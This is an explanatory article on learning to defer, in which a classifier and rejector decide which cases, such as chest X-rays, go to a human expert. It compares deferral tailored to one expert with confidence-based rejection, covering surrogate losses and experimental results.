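# Deferral tailored to one expert versus deferral that survives a change of expert

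## How a model and a human expert divide decisions

In deferral, an automated system decides some cases itself and hands the rest to a person, called the expert, whose answer is final. Online platforms moderate content this way. Software filters out what is plainly unacceptable, and human moderators screen the rest. Designers can fit the system to one expert, using that expert's past decisions to learn which cases to hand over, or they can have it hand over whatever it is unsure of, whoever the expert is. Fitting the system to one expert can make the pair more accurate, but the system can go wrong when someone else replaces that expert.

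Under deferral, the system chooses whether it or the expert decides each case. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) distinguishes this from the more familiar advisory arrangement, where a person always makes the decision and the system chooses only what information to show them. Under deferral, then, no human reviews the cases the system keeps, and nothing checks the expert's decisions on the rest.

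### A chest X-ray system and the radiologist on duty

Chest X-rays account for around 40% of diagnostic imaging, and Britain has 30% fewer radiologists than it needs. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) examines a workflow in which software reports normal films without human input and radiologists read the rest. One product, from the company Oxipit, already has a European CE mark for autonomously reporting films with no abnormality. British law still forbids this because its medical radiation rules require a human operator to sign the report.

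Such a system has two parts, a classifier and a rejector. The classifier predicts the answer, here "normal" or "abnormal". For each film, the rejector decides whether to use the classifier's answer or send the film to the radiologist on duty. The two parts can be separate models or share one network with an extra output that means "defer", as in Mozannar and Sontag's *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020).

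The deferral rate is the share of cases that go to the expert. Many papers instead report coverage, the share the system keeps. Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, reviewed eleven studies of software that picks out normal films, including one of their own. The software sorted between 15.0% and 99.8% of films by itself, 42.3% on average, so deferral rates ranged from 85% down to 0.2%. The lowest share sorted was for British hospital patients, and the highest was for about a million films from the general population in India. A low deferral rate is not good in itself. In the Indian study, the software missed 1,011 of the 3,033 abnormal films.

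Two further quantities measure how well the arrangement works. Suppose 1,000 films arrive in a week. The system keeps 400 and gets 4 wrong, and the radiologist reads the other 600 and gets 30 wrong. Team accuracy, the share of all cases answered correctly by whoever handled them, is 96.6%. Standalone accuracy is what the classifier would score if it answered every case itself. If it would have got 90 of the radiologist's 600 films wrong, its standalone accuracy is 90.6%. The classifier's 99% accuracy on the films it keeps is a separate measure, which a designer can often raise by deferring more films.

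### The team loss

To train or judge such a system, a designer needs one number that covers both parties. Write x for what the system has to go on (the film), y for the true answer, and m for the expert's answer. The classifier's answer is h(x), and the rejector's output r(x) is 1 if the case goes to the expert and 0 if the system keeps it. Mozannar and Sontag define the team loss as

L(h, r) = E[ 1{h(x) ≠ y} · 1{r(x) = 0} + 1{m ≠ y} · 1{r(x) = 1} ]

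Here 1{…} equals 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over cases and over the expert's answers. L counts the classifier's error on a kept film and the radiologist's error on a deferred film, so the other's answer on that film has no effect. Team accuracy is 1 − L.

This form counts a missed tumour and a false alarm equally, which can mislead when disease is rare. In the Indian data only 0.3% of films were abnormal, so a system that always answered "normal" would have been 99.7% accurate. Mozannar and Sontag's general version allows any penalty for each kind of error and can add one for using the expert's time. The reasoning that follows still holds, with expected penalties in place of chances of error.

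A less visible assumption is that the expert's accuracy on a given kind of case doesn't depend on what the rejector does or the time of day. Nash and colleagues doubt that accuracy is independent of the rejector, because radiologists who no longer read normal films have a harder and more tiring workload, and their sense of what normal looks like may shift. On time of day, *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a mammography workshop with 197 radiologists in which specificity, the share of healthy cases correctly cleared, was 82.74% in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning. So the accuracy used in the formula may change even if the system keeps the same radiologist.

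### The best possible rejector

Given a classifier, which films should the system hand over? Take a single film x. Let κ(x) be the chance that the classifier is right on a film like this one, and α(x) the chance that the expert is. Keeping the film costs an expected error of 1 − κ(x), and deferring it costs 1 − α(x). The team loss is the average of whichever cost the rejector picks:

L(h, r) = E[ (1 − r(x)) · (1 − κ(x)) + r(x) · (1 − α(x)) ]

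Multiplying out and regrouping gives

team accuracy = E[κ(x)] + E[ r(x) · (α(x) − κ(x)) ]

The first term is the classifier's standalone accuracy. The second is everything that deferral adds or takes away, since each film handed over contributes the difference between the expert's chance and the classifier's. What the rejector does with one film has no effect on the contribution of another, so it can settle them one at a time. It should defer where the difference is positive and keep the film where it is negative. Ties make no difference to accuracy, and the usual convention is to defer them:

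r*(x) = 1 if α(x) ≥ κ(x), and 0 otherwise.

Mozannar and Sontag prove this when the classifier is also the best possible one, so that κ(x) is the probability of the most likely answer. In their result, the best classifier is the same one a designer would want without an expert. Because a real classifier has limited capacity and data, it can be worthwhile to adapt the classifier to the expert as well.

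The rule compares the classifier's chance of being right with the radiologist's, so the classifier's uncertainty alone does not determine who decides. If the classifier has a 65% chance of being right on a film and the radiologist is right on only 60% of films of that kind, the film should stay with the classifier. If the classifier has a 90% chance and the radiologist 97%, the film should go to the radiologist.

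With the best rejector, team accuracy equals the average of the larger of α(x) and κ(x), so it is at least as high as that of the better party working alone. It is higher only if the classifier is more accurate on some cases and the expert on others. If a radiologist were more accurate than the classifier on every kind of film, the rejector would send every film to the radiologist, and the classifier would not improve the team's accuracy.

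The expert may also have information that the system lacks, such as the patient's history or an earlier scan, so an expert can outperform even the best possible film-only classifier on some cases. The rejector has to identify those cases from the film alone. The chance α(x) averages over the expert's extra information.

Expert time is scarce, and a deferral rule can account for this with either a fixed penalty c for each deferral or a cap on how many cases the expert can take. With a penalty, *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) gives the best rule for a fixed classifier. When the goal is plain accuracy, that rule defers only if the expert's advantage α(x) − κ(x) is at least c. Under a cap, the best policy is to defer the cases with the largest advantage until the expert's time runs out. Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*,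 criticize the learning-to-defer literature for ignoring limits on expert capacity. Their running example is fraud detection, where analysts may have time to review only 5% of purchases.

### One named expert, or nobody in particular

For every case, the rule needs the classifier's chance of being right and the expert's. The classifier's chance is easier to estimate, because classifiers produce a confidence score that a designer can check against cases with known answers. The expert's chance has to be estimated from evidence about that person.

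In tailored deferral, the designer collects one particular expert's past decisions on cases with known answers and fits the rejector to them, so that it hands over the kinds of cases this expert gets right. Confidence-based rejection, also called selective prediction, uses no information about the expert and defers whenever the classifier's confidence falls below a threshold.

Confidence-based rejection is much older than learning to defer. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, worked out when a machine that reads printed characters should decline to answer, and Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, derived how errors fall as rejections rise. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, included the human's errors in the objective and called the result learning to defer.

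Madras and colleagues also proved that learning to defer reduces to learning to reject when the expert's expected loss is the same on every case. In the rule above, α(x) then becomes a constant, so the decision only requires comparing the classifier's confidence with a fixed number.

Human accuracy is rarely the same across all kinds of cases. Mozannar and Sontag simulated an average annotator from crowd workers' labels on small photographs, and it was right on 91.0% of cats and 97.8% of horses. Mou and colleagues report that the balanced accuracy (the mean of sensitivity and specificity) of three radiologists reading chest X-rays for five findings ranged from 0.695 on consolidation to 0.885 on pleural effusion. Madras and colleagues show how ignoring this variation can do harm, using the example of a melanoma-detection model that is poor at detecting non-pigmented melanoma and so passes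 those patients to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at detecting it, the model should have made the prediction itself despite its uncertainty.

Tailoring deferral to one expert takes more data, though. Leitão and colleagues point out that learning to defer requires the human's answer on every training case, while an organisation that already defers has human answers only on the cases it deferred. Fraud analysts see the purchases that were hard for the model, and their performance on those is a poor guide to their performance on the rest. A proposal by Nash and colleagues may offer one remedy. To audit the software, they would have radiologists report a random selection of the films it had called normal. With a reliable reference diagnosis, those readings would also show how well the radiologists do on cases that the rejector leaves to the model.

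The deeper difficulty is that α(x) is specific to one expert. Madras and colleagues argued that a designer need not have data from one specific decision-maker and could pool data from many, since research on human decisions finds common trends, and a model trained on some people might then work for others. Whether it does depends on how similar the experts' errors are. If radiologists tend to misread the same films, a chance estimated from one of them is a decent guess for the next, and a replacement does little damage. If their strengths differ, the rejector will keep sending the new radiologist the films that suited the old one.

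### An illustrative example

The table below illustrates the second possibility with invented figures. Cases fall into three types, and each percentage is the share of that type that the classifier or expert gets right.

| Case type | Share of cases | General classifier | Specialised classifier | Expert 1 | Expert 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 95% | 95% | 90% | 90% |
| B | 20% | 80% | 60% | 95% | 70% |
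| C | 20% | 70% | 80% | 65% | 85% |
| All cases | 100% | 87% | 85% | 86% | 85% |

In the X-ray setting, type A might be ordinary films, and B and C two kinds of finding on which radiologists differ. Expert 1 is the person on duty when the designers build the system, and Expert 2 is the replacement. Only one point separates them in the bottom row, but Expert 1 is 25 points ahead on type B and Expert 2 is 20 points ahead on type C. A hospital that looked only at the bottom row would miss these differences and think the two nearly interchangeable.

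The general classifier is trained in the ordinary way, without an expert. The specialised classifier is trained jointly with a rejector to work with Expert 1, so it can be less accurate on cases likely to be deferred to that expert. It is 20 points less accurate than the general classifier on type B, where Expert 1 is strong, and 10 points more accurate on type C, where Expert 1 is weak. Its standalone accuracy is two points lower.

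Each classifier's confidence equals its accuracy. For example, the general classifier has 80% confidence on every type B case and is right on 80% of them. The type of a case is clear from the input, so a rejector can treat the three types differently. Neither expert gets better or worse during the day. With these simplifications, any difference in team accuracy comes from the rule and from which expert is on duty.

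## How training around one expert raises team accuracy

Tailored deferral to Expert 1 starts from past films x, each with the correct diagnosis y and Expert 1's reading m. The diagnosis must come from someone other than Expert 1, or Expert 1 would always appear correct. *Who Should Predict?* (Mozannar, Lang and colleagues, 2023) suggests that three or more radiologists could agree on y while a radiologist outside that group supplies m.

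The designer wants to use these entries to find the classifier and rejector with the lowest team loss, but minimising that loss directly rarely works. Neural networks learn by gradient descent, in which each step changes the network's parameters slightly in whatever direction lowers the loss. The team loss counts mistakes, so a small step usually leaves it the same and gives no direction to follow. The problem is also hard for simpler models. Mozannar and colleagues studied classifiers and rejectors that each split the cases with a straight line, or its equivalent in more dimensions. They proved that even when some such pair makes no mistakes, no efficient algorithm can be sure of finding a pair noticeably better than a coin flip, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory (NP ≠ RP) is false. Designers therefore minimise a surrogate loss, a smooth stand-in whose minimum should give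 the same decisions as the minimum of the team loss.

### The surrogate loss

Much later work builds on the surrogate that Mozannar and Sontag published in 2020. It needs one change to an ordinary classifier. A classifier with K possible answers computes a score g for each answer, and theirs computes one more score, g_⊥, for "defer". The softmax function turns the K + 1 scores into positive shares that add up to 1:

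p_i = exp(g_i) / Σ_j exp(g_j)

Write p_y for the share of the true answer and p_⊥ for the share of "defer". The loss on one case is

loss = −log p_y − 1{m = y} · log p_⊥

The term −log p_y is the cross-entropy loss used to train ordinary classifiers. It applies to every case, is zero when the true answer's share is 1, and grows without limit as that share approaches 0. The other term is the same loss for the "defer" output, but the factor 1{m = y} makes it apply only when the expert got the case right.

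Suppose that early in training the network sees an abnormal film and assigns shares of 0.5 to "abnormal", 0.3 to "normal" and 0.2 to "defer". If the expert misread the film as normal, only the cross-entropy term counts, and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. A training step then raises the score for "abnormal" by 0.5 units and lowers "normal" by 0.3 and "defer" by 0.2. This makes the network more likely to diagnose such films correctly and less likely to send them to this expert.

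If the expert read the film correctly, the loss includes both terms and equals 0.69 + 1.61 = 2.30. Each term raises the score of its own output and lowers all the others, so their effects partly cancel. The net step raises "defer" by 0.6 units, lowers "normal" by 0.6, and leaves "abnormal" unchanged.

Over many films of the same kind these steps settle into a balance. Let η_i be the chance that answer i is the true one and α the chance that the expert is right. The average loss on such films is −Σ η_i log p_i − α log p_⊥, and it is lowest when the shares are proportional to their weights:

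p_i = η_i / (1 + α) and p_⊥ = α / (1 + α)

If the most likely answer is right on 80% of these films and the expert on 95%, "defer" gets a share of 0.49 and the most likely answer gets 0.41. At run time, the system sends a new film to the radiologist if "defer" has the highest score, and otherwise reports the answer with the highest score. Because both shares have the same denominator, "defer" scores highest exactly when α is larger than the chance that the most likely answer is right, as the best rule r* requires. A surrogate with this property is called "consistent". The guarantee assumes unlimited data and a network that can represent any function.

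The same scores also work when expert time is capped. In an X-ray experiment, Mozannar and Sontag deferred the films where the "defer" score exceeded the best answer's score by the most.

### Routing and specialisation

A rejector can raise team accuracy without any change to the classifier. In the example, the general classifier scores 87% alone. Two-stage training leaves it unchanged and fits a rejector to Expert 1's record. Expert 1 is more accurate than the classifier on type B (95% against 80%) and less accurate on types A and C, so the rejector defers only type B. The classifier is least certain on type C but still handles those films, because Expert 1 is right on only 65% of them. Joint training instead produces the specialised classifier, again with type B deferred.

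| Arrangement | Type A (60%) | Type B (20%) | Type C (20%) | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General classifier, no deferral | 95% | 80% | 70% | 87% |
| General classifier, rejector fitted to Expert 1 | 95% | 95% (Expert 1) | 70% | 90% |
| Specialised classifier, trained jointly for Expert 1 | 95% | 95% (Expert 1) | 80% | 92% |

Routing raises accuracy from 87% to 90%, because a fifth of the cases go to an expert who is 15 points more likely to be right. Specialisation adds another 2 points, all from type C, and brings accuracy to 92%. The specialised classifier is weak on type B, but this doesn't lower team accuracy as long as Expert 1 answers those films. With specialisation, deferral contributes 7 points to team accuracy instead of 3, which outweighs the 2 points of standalone accuracy lost by specialising.

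### Why specialisation depends on a limited classifier

The best possible classifier is the same whoever the expert is. No classifier can do better than giving the most likely answer on the films the system keeps, and its answers on deferred films make no difference. If the general classifier already gave the most likely answer on every type C film, making it worse on type B films would not raise team accuracy.

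Real classifiers have limited parameters and training examples, so fitting one kind of film better can mean fitting another worse. Mozannar and Sontag illustrate this with two groups of cases and a classifier that has to be a single straight line. The expert classifies the larger group perfectly. A line fitted to all the cases doesn't properly separate the classes in either group. If the rejector sends the larger group to the expert, the line has to fit only the smaller group, which it can do.

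Mozannar and Sontag also simulated this situation 200 times with random data, and the joint system beat the two-stage one by 6.39 points on average (95% interval 3.71 to 9.06). This gain required a change to the loss. The standard loss applies the cross-entropy term in full even to films that will go to the expert, so training still uses up capacity on them. The modified loss multiplies that term by a weight whenever the expert is right. The joint system achieved the gain with a weight of zero, but only matched the two-stage system with a weight of 0.5 or 1. Any weight other than 1 gives up the guarantee of consistency.

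Mozannar and colleagues addressed the same problem in 2023 with a different loss, −2 log(p_y + 1{m = y} · p_⊥). For the abnormal film that the expert read correctly, this loss adds the shares of "abnormal" and "defer" to get 0.7, so training can lower the loss by raising either one. The network isn't penalised for failing to learn a film that it hands over. On artificial data where a pair of straight lines could achieve perfect team accuracy, this loss reached 97.9%, against 89.1% for the 2020 loss and 91.8% for two-stage training.

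The paper could not establish whether its loss was also consistent in the 2020 sense. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) credit a 2024 paper with the first family of losses that has both guarantees, and they extend the family to systems with several experts. In its simplest form for one expert, the loss is 1 − p_y when the expert is wrong and 1 − (p_y + p_⊥) when the expert is right. This is the probability that the system makes a mistake if it picks each output with probability equal to its share, so the loss is a smoothed version of the team loss.

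In *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans*, Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022) bound how much accuracy a team can lose when the classifier is trained alone, before the rejector, instead of jointly with it. Their results cover tasks with two possible answers and unlimited data, and depend on a model family's VC dimension, the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. For any family of classifiers with VC dimension d, some task and some expert exist for which two-stage training ends up at least 1/(d + 1) less accurate than joint training. Straight lines in a plane have a VC dimension of 3, so the loss can reach 25 percentage points. For well-chosen families, the loss is at most the rejector's VC dimension divided by the classifier's, which is one percentage point if the classifier's is a hundred times larger.

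These bounds describe the worst case, so they don't predict the gap on an ordinary task. In an experiment on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Charusaie and colleagues enlarged the classifier step by step while keeping the rejector fixed. The advantage of joint training shrank, consistent with the theorem.

### How much expert data each method needs

Joint training can use only the cases that the expert has answered. Two-stage training can fit the classifier to every case with a known answer and use the expert's record for the rejector alone. This favours two-stage training in hospitals, which usually have far more diagnosed films than any one radiologist has read. On CIFAR-10, Charusaie and colleagues found that two-stage training was more accurate when the expert had labelled only a small part of the data. Starting joint training from a classifier fitted to the cases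 the expert had not labelled narrowed the gap but did not close it.

Mozannar and Sontag seem to report the opposite. With only 2,000 CIFAR-10 training images, their joint system reached 70.12% accuracy and the two-stage system reached 62.33%. But every image came with the expert's answer, so the two-stage system had no extra data to use, and it had to train two networks, while the joint system trained one. The joint system also deferred 64% of cases to the expert, compared with 27% for the two-stage system.

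A designer can also estimate an expert's missing answers. In another experiment, Mozannar and Sontag had human annotators' labels for 5,000 photographs and none for a further 50,000. They trained a model on the 5,000 to predict where the annotators err, used its predictions for the other 50,000, and then trained jointly on all the photographs. Team accuracy was 96.29%, compared with 95.09% for two-stage training. The simulated average annotator scored 95.22% alone, so the two-stage system did no better than sending every photograph to a person. The joint system again deferred more often, in 48% of cases compared with 21%.

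Choosing which cases the expert answers can also save data. Charusaie and colleagues keep a set of candidate models of where the expert errs and ask the expert only about cases on which the candidates disagree. In theory, the number of answers needed grows with log(1/ε), where ε is the acceptable error, compared with roughly 1/ε² for randomly chosen cases. The proof assumes that some candidate describes the expert's errors perfectly and that some classifier and rejector together make no mistakes. These assumptions are unlikely to hold for a radiologist.

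Researchers still work on two-stage training, partly because many designers start from a classifier they can't retrain. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) is a recent example.

### When the two sides have different information

The argument that the best classifier ignores the expert depends on the classifier and the rejector using the same input. When their inputs differ, training the classifier around one expert can raise team accuracy even with unlimited data and capacity. In *Designing Algorithmic Delegates*, Greenwood, Levy and colleagues (2025) study the reverse arrangement, in which a person decides whether to hand a case to software and does not review what the software does. They prove that the best software for this role can be arbitrarily better than software designed to be as accurate as possible on its own.

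Their proof uses four equally likely cases. The right action in each is a number, and the loss is the squared distance from it. With the free value in their example set to 10, the right actions are:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 10 |

The person can see which row a case is in, but the software's only input is the column. Software designed for all four cases answers 0 in column 1 and 5.5, the average of 1 and 10, in column 2. The person's best choice is to keep row 1, guessing 0.5, and hand over row 2. The team's average loss is then about 5.2, nearly all of it from row 2. Software designed only for row 2 answers 0 and 10 and makes no errors there. The person still keeps row 1, and the average loss falls to 0.125. Replacing the 10 with larger numbers raises the loss with the first software without limit, while the loss with the second stays at 0.125.

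The designer in this model knows the task completely, so a shortage of data is not a factor. The constraint is that the software cannot distinguish row 1 from row 2 and must give both the same answer. If the person hands over only row 2, the handover shows that the case is in row 2. The same reasoning should apply to a deferral system whose classifier has only the film and whose rejector has other inputs, such as the patient's ward or age.

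Finding the best delegate is computationally hard in general. A designer can instead release a general tool, see which cases people hand to it, retrain it on those and repeat. Greenwood and colleagues show that this process always converges, though possibly to a poor design. In their simulations of simple linear tasks, the process came close to the best design as the number of features grew.

### Measured gains

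The experiments usually cited for these gains date from 2020 to 2023 and used networks that were modest even then. In *Learning to Complement Humans*, Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar (2020) trained models on two tasks with real human answers. One was sorting galaxies into five classes, with 10,000 training images. The expert was a single volunteer, and the true answer was the consensus of more than 30. The other was finding breast cancer in 127 lymph node slides, with expert answers from pathologists working under time pressure. The training loss is computed on a weighted average of the classifier's and the expert's answers, with weight q on the expert. When q is close to 1, the classifier's answer has little effect on the loss, so training concentrates on the cases where q is low.

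In both tasks, the combined systems did better than either the human or the machine alone. Joint training helped most when the model had limited capacity, as the theory predicts. It also helped more when one kind of error was penalized more heavily than the other, because a model that can't avoid every error then gains more from focusing on avoiding those errors. Joint training also shifted the classifier's errors by putting more weight on cases that people found difficult.

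Mozannar and Sontag's test on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, shows the size of the gains more clearly. Their simulated expert was right 94% of the time on the first k classes and guessed on the rest. They compared joint training with a two-stage system they call the confidence baseline. Despite its name, the baseline also uses the expert's record. One network estimates the classifier's chance of being right, another estimates the expert's, and the party with the higher estimate decides.

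For k from 30 to 90, they report that joint training was 1.60 points more accurate on average than the two-stage system, though their detailed results average 1.65. When the expert knew only 10 or 20 classes, the two systems were within 0.2 points of each other, and when the expert knew all 100, the two-stage system was slightly ahead. So joint training helped when the expert was strong on part of the task and weak on the rest.

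The classifier alone scored 79.28%. With k at 50, the two-stage system reached 81.92% and the joint system 83.80%, much like the 87%, 90% and 92% in the example. Specialisation explains only part of the joint system's 1.9-point gain over the two-stage system. The joint system was more accurate on the cases it kept (86.4% against 84.6%), but it also routed better, since the expert was right on 76.1% of the cases it deferred and 64.4% of those the two-stage system deferred. It also deferred more cases (25% against 13%), so some of the gain would disappear if expert time is expensive.

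Their chest X-ray experiment avoids that last problem by comparing systems at equal deferral rates. The simulated radiologist was always right on films that showed a support device and right on 70% of the others. The measure was the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that the system ranks a random diseased film above a random healthy one. Across five findings, joint training's best score was 0.016 to 0.043 higher than the two-stage system's best. Its lead over a rejector that used only the classifier's confidence was roughly twice as large, which suggests that routing and joint training contributed about equally. When the radiologist was equally accurate on both kinds of film, the two-stage system and the confidence-only system tied, because routing had no difference in accuracy to use.

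These X-ray and CIFAR-100 experts were all simulated, with strengths that followed neat boundaries. In 2023, Mozannar and colleagues ran a broader benchmark that included answers from real people. The table gives team accuracy for four of the methods they tested, averaged over five random data splits.

| Task | Joint, 2020 loss | Joint, 2023 loss | Two-stage | Classifier's confidence only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
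| CIFAR-10, simulated expert perfect on 5 classes | 78.5% | 79.5% | 62.1% | 74.7% |
| CIFAR-10, human annotators | 96.0% | 96.9% | 96.8% | 96.6% |
| Hate speech | 91.3% | 92.4% | 92.1% | 92.6% |
| Predicting reoffending | 66.8% | 67.0% | 67.7% | 67.8% |
| Photographs, noise level 80 | 90.8% | 91.2% | 90.8% | 91.0% |
| Photographs, noise level 95 | 87.2% | 86.5% | 86.8% | 87.5% |
| Photographs, noise level 110 | 79.1% | 80.2% | 79.2% | 80.9% |
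| Photographs, noise level 125 | 70.7% | 75.5% | 74.3% | 75.6% |
| Chest X-rays, pneumothorax | 96.3% | 97.6% | 97.8% | 97.2% |
| Chest X-rays, airspace opacity | 90.8% | 91.3% | 90.5% | 89.9% |

The better joint method beat confidence-only rejection by almost five points with the simulated expert, but with human answers it ranged from 1.0 point worse to 1.4 points better. Confidence-only rejection was the best of the four methods on hate speech, on predicting reoffending and at three of the four noise levels.

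The benchmark is a weak test of tailoring to one person, though. For hate speech and the X-rays, the "expert" on each case was an annotator picked at random, so any one person's habits were mixed with everyone else's. Some of the datasets are also small. The noisy photograph set has 1,200 images, a fifth of them held back for testing, so one percentage point of accuracy is two or three images. Several of the models also started from networks already trained on large datasets, which weakens the case for specialisation. Designers usually start that way today, so the larger gains from the small networks of 2020 probably overstate what they would see now.

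A further experiment shows that a classifier can specialise even when the expert has no particular strengths. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, by Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, models a person who is equally accurate on every case. The person accepts the classifier's answer when its confidence is high enough and otherwise solves the case alone. The threshold is a − λ/(1 + β), where a is the person's accuracy, λ the amount deducted from the team's payoff when the person solves a case, and β the penalty for a mistake. For a person who is always right, with λ = 0.5 and β = 1, the threshold is 75%. The person doesn't use the classifier's answers below the threshold, so training for the team's payoff can give up accuracy there to get more correct answers above it.

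On an artificial dataset designed to show the effect, training a linear classifier this way raised the team's expected payoff from 0.524 to 0.626 but lowered the classifier's standalone accuracy. Expected payoff gives credit in proportion to the probability that the classifier puts on the true answer. Bansal and colleagues also computed the team's actual payoff from right and wrong decisions. On that measure, the new training did worse than ordinary training on all four real datasets (credit risk, loans, reoffending and hospital deaths), with both linear models and small neural networks. The mismatch between the two measures remained when they searched exhaustively over simple two-feature versions of the tasks to rule out poor optimisation as the cause.

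## What the tailored classifier loses on its own

In the example, specialising for Expert 1 lowers the classifier's standalone accuracy from 87% to 85%. The designer accepts this drop because specialising helps the team. Joint training can also weaken a classifier by accident. Common surrogate losses flatten the classifier's scores when the designer penalises each deferral or trains with several experts at once, and team accuracy usually falls too.

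### Weakness on the cases the expert takes

The deliberate weakness is easiest to see in the 2023 loss from Mozannar and colleagues, −2 log(p_y + 1{m = y} · p_⊥). Suppose the expert read an abnormal film correctly, and the network already gives "defer" a probability of 0.98 and splits the rest evenly between "abnormal" and "normal". As a classifier, the network does no better than a coin flip on this film. But the loss is only 0.02, and the next training step raises the score for "abnormal" by about 0.0002 units. Ordinary training would raise it by 0.5, and the 2020 loss by 0.98. Under the 2023 loss, once the rejector reliably defers films of this kind, the classifier learns almost nothing more about them.

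The 2023 paper warns that if the rejector defers often, the classifier can end up with high error across a large part of the data. A consistency guarantee doesn't prevent this. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024) proved in *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* that the 2023 paper's loss is consistent, a question that paper had left open. But consistency concerns only the team's decisions, which don't include the classifier's answers on deferred cases. If the expert is always right on some kind of film, the loss reaches its minimum of zero when "defer" has the whole share, whichever answer ranks second.

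### How a charge for deferral flattens the scores

Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues showed in *Post-hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* that building a fixed penalty c for each deferral into the 2020 loss makes the classifier underfit, meaning it does poorly even on its training data.

The cause lies in how the general form of the 2020 loss turns costs into weights. The weight of each output is the largest possible cost minus the cost of choosing that output. Without a charge, the largest cost is 1, for a mistake. The true answer then has weight 1, wrong answers have weight 0, and "defer" has weight 1 if the expert is right and 0 otherwise. With a charge, the most expensive outcome is deferring to an expert who gets the case wrong, which costs 1 + c. Every weight is now measured from that higher figure:

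| Output | Cost | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| True answer | 0 | 1 + c |
| Each wrong answer | 1 | c |
| Defer, expert right | c | 1 |
| Defer, expert wrong | 1 + c | 0 |

Multiplying each weight by the negative logarithm of the output's share, and adding up, gives

loss = −log p_y − 1{m = y} · log p_⊥ − c · Σ_i log p_i

where the sum runs over all K possible answers. The first two terms are the loss without a charge. The last term is small only when every answer, right or wrong, has a sizeable share. It has the same effect as replacing the true answer in the training data with a mixture of the true answer and a uniform spread over all answers, a technique called label smoothing.

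Write η_i again for the chance that answer i is the true one, and α for the chance that the expert is right. The average loss is lowest at

p_i = (η_i + c) / (1 + Kc + α) and p_⊥ = α / (1 + Kc + α)

The order of the answers is unchanged, and "defer" scores highest exactly when α exceeds the best answer's chance by more than c, so the loss is still consistent. But the gap between the scores of the best answer and the runner-up is now the gap between their true chances divided by 1 + Kc + α.

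Suppose that the best answer has an 80% chance of being true and the runner-up 10%, that the expert always gets such cases wrong, and that c is 0.1. With 100 possible answers, the two shares are 0.082 and 0.018, so the gap shrinks from 0.7 to 0.064. With limited data, a network can easily rank two such close shares in the wrong order and then give the wrong answer. The gap shrinks much less when there are only two answers, as in the X-ray example. If their chances are 80% and 20%, it falls from 0.6 to 0.5.

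Mozannar and Sontag's original version is slightly tighter because it computes the largest cost separately for each case. This removes the smoothing on cases the expert gets right but leaves it on cases the expert gets wrong, where the team most needs a good classifier.

Narasimhan and colleagues trained a small network on CIFAR-100 to defer to a larger one, and the small network's training accuracy dropped markedly as they raised the penalty for deferring. At high penalties, the combined system did clearly worse than the same small network trained normally and used alone.

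Liu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Underfitting in Learning to Defer with Consistent Losses*, measured the damage by comparing the standard loss with a corrected version that has no smoothing term. They reused the simulated expert from Mozannar and Sontag's CIFAR-100 test, skilled in half of the classes, and counted mistakes plus deferral charges per 100 cases. With a charge of 0.1 per deferral, the total was 22.2 for the standard loss and 20.6 for the corrected one. With a charge of 0.4, the totals were 35.3 and 24.4. About five points of each of the last two totals are charges, so the systems got roughly 30% and 20% of cases wrong. On CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, the difference at a charge of 0.4 was four points.

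A charge of 0.4 is high, since it counts five deferrals as equal to two mistakes. At the lower charge of 0.1, the smoothing made the result less than two points worse in every comparison that used the 2020 loss.

### Several experts flatten the scores without a charge

To guard against losing any one radiologist, a hospital with a rota could train on all its radiologists' records and have the rejector assign each film to one of them. But Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) found in *When More Experts Hurt* that adding experts made both the classifier and the team worse, even with no penalty for deferral. This happened even though, in theory, an extra expert can't hurt, because the best rejector would send no films to anyone who adds nothing.

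The standard loss for this setting has one "defer" output for each expert and one −log term for every expert who got the case right. The best shares for the answers are then

p_i = η_i / (1 + A)

where A is the sum of all the experts' chances of being right. With one expert, A is at most 1, so the shares at worst halve. With 20 experts who are each right 75% of the time, A is 15 and the shares shrink to a sixteenth. An answer with an 80% chance of being true gets a share of 0.05, and one with a 20% chance gets 0.0125. A charge for deferral does more damage the more possible answers there are, whereas this effect grows with the number of experts and would also affect a system that only sorts films into normal and abnormal.

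*Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) describes a related effect on individual training steps. Training weights each case by one plus the number of experts who got it right, so a case that six of eight experts got right counts seven times as much as in ordinary training. Experts mostly agree on easy cases, so training concentrates on these and neglects the borderline ones where the choice between classifier and expert matters.

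The table shows the percentage of cases the team got wrong in four of Liu and colleagues' tests. PiCCE, short for "pick the confident and correct expert", is the paper's own corrected loss.

| Task | Number of experts | Standard loss | PiCCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, simulated animal specialists | 4 | 18.5% | 18.3% |
| | 20 | 21.1% | 18.1% |
| ImageNet photographs, simulated dog specialists | 4 | 42.7% | 42.1% |
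| | 20 | 48.0% | 41.3% |
| Mouse bone images, professional annotators | 2 | 15.2% | 15.2% |
| | 8 | 16.7% | 13.4% |
| Colon tissue, two pathologists plus simulated copies | 2 | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| | 8 | 3.4% | 2.0% |

With the standard loss, adding experts increased the error on every task. Another common loss, which treats each output as a separate yes-or-no question, did much worse on the dog photographs, where its error rose from 45.8% to 66.6%. On the mouse bone images, the deferral rate under the standard loss rose from 39% to 56%, while under PiCCE it rose from 31% to 39%. A weakened classifier compares favorably with the experts less often, so it defers more cases to them.

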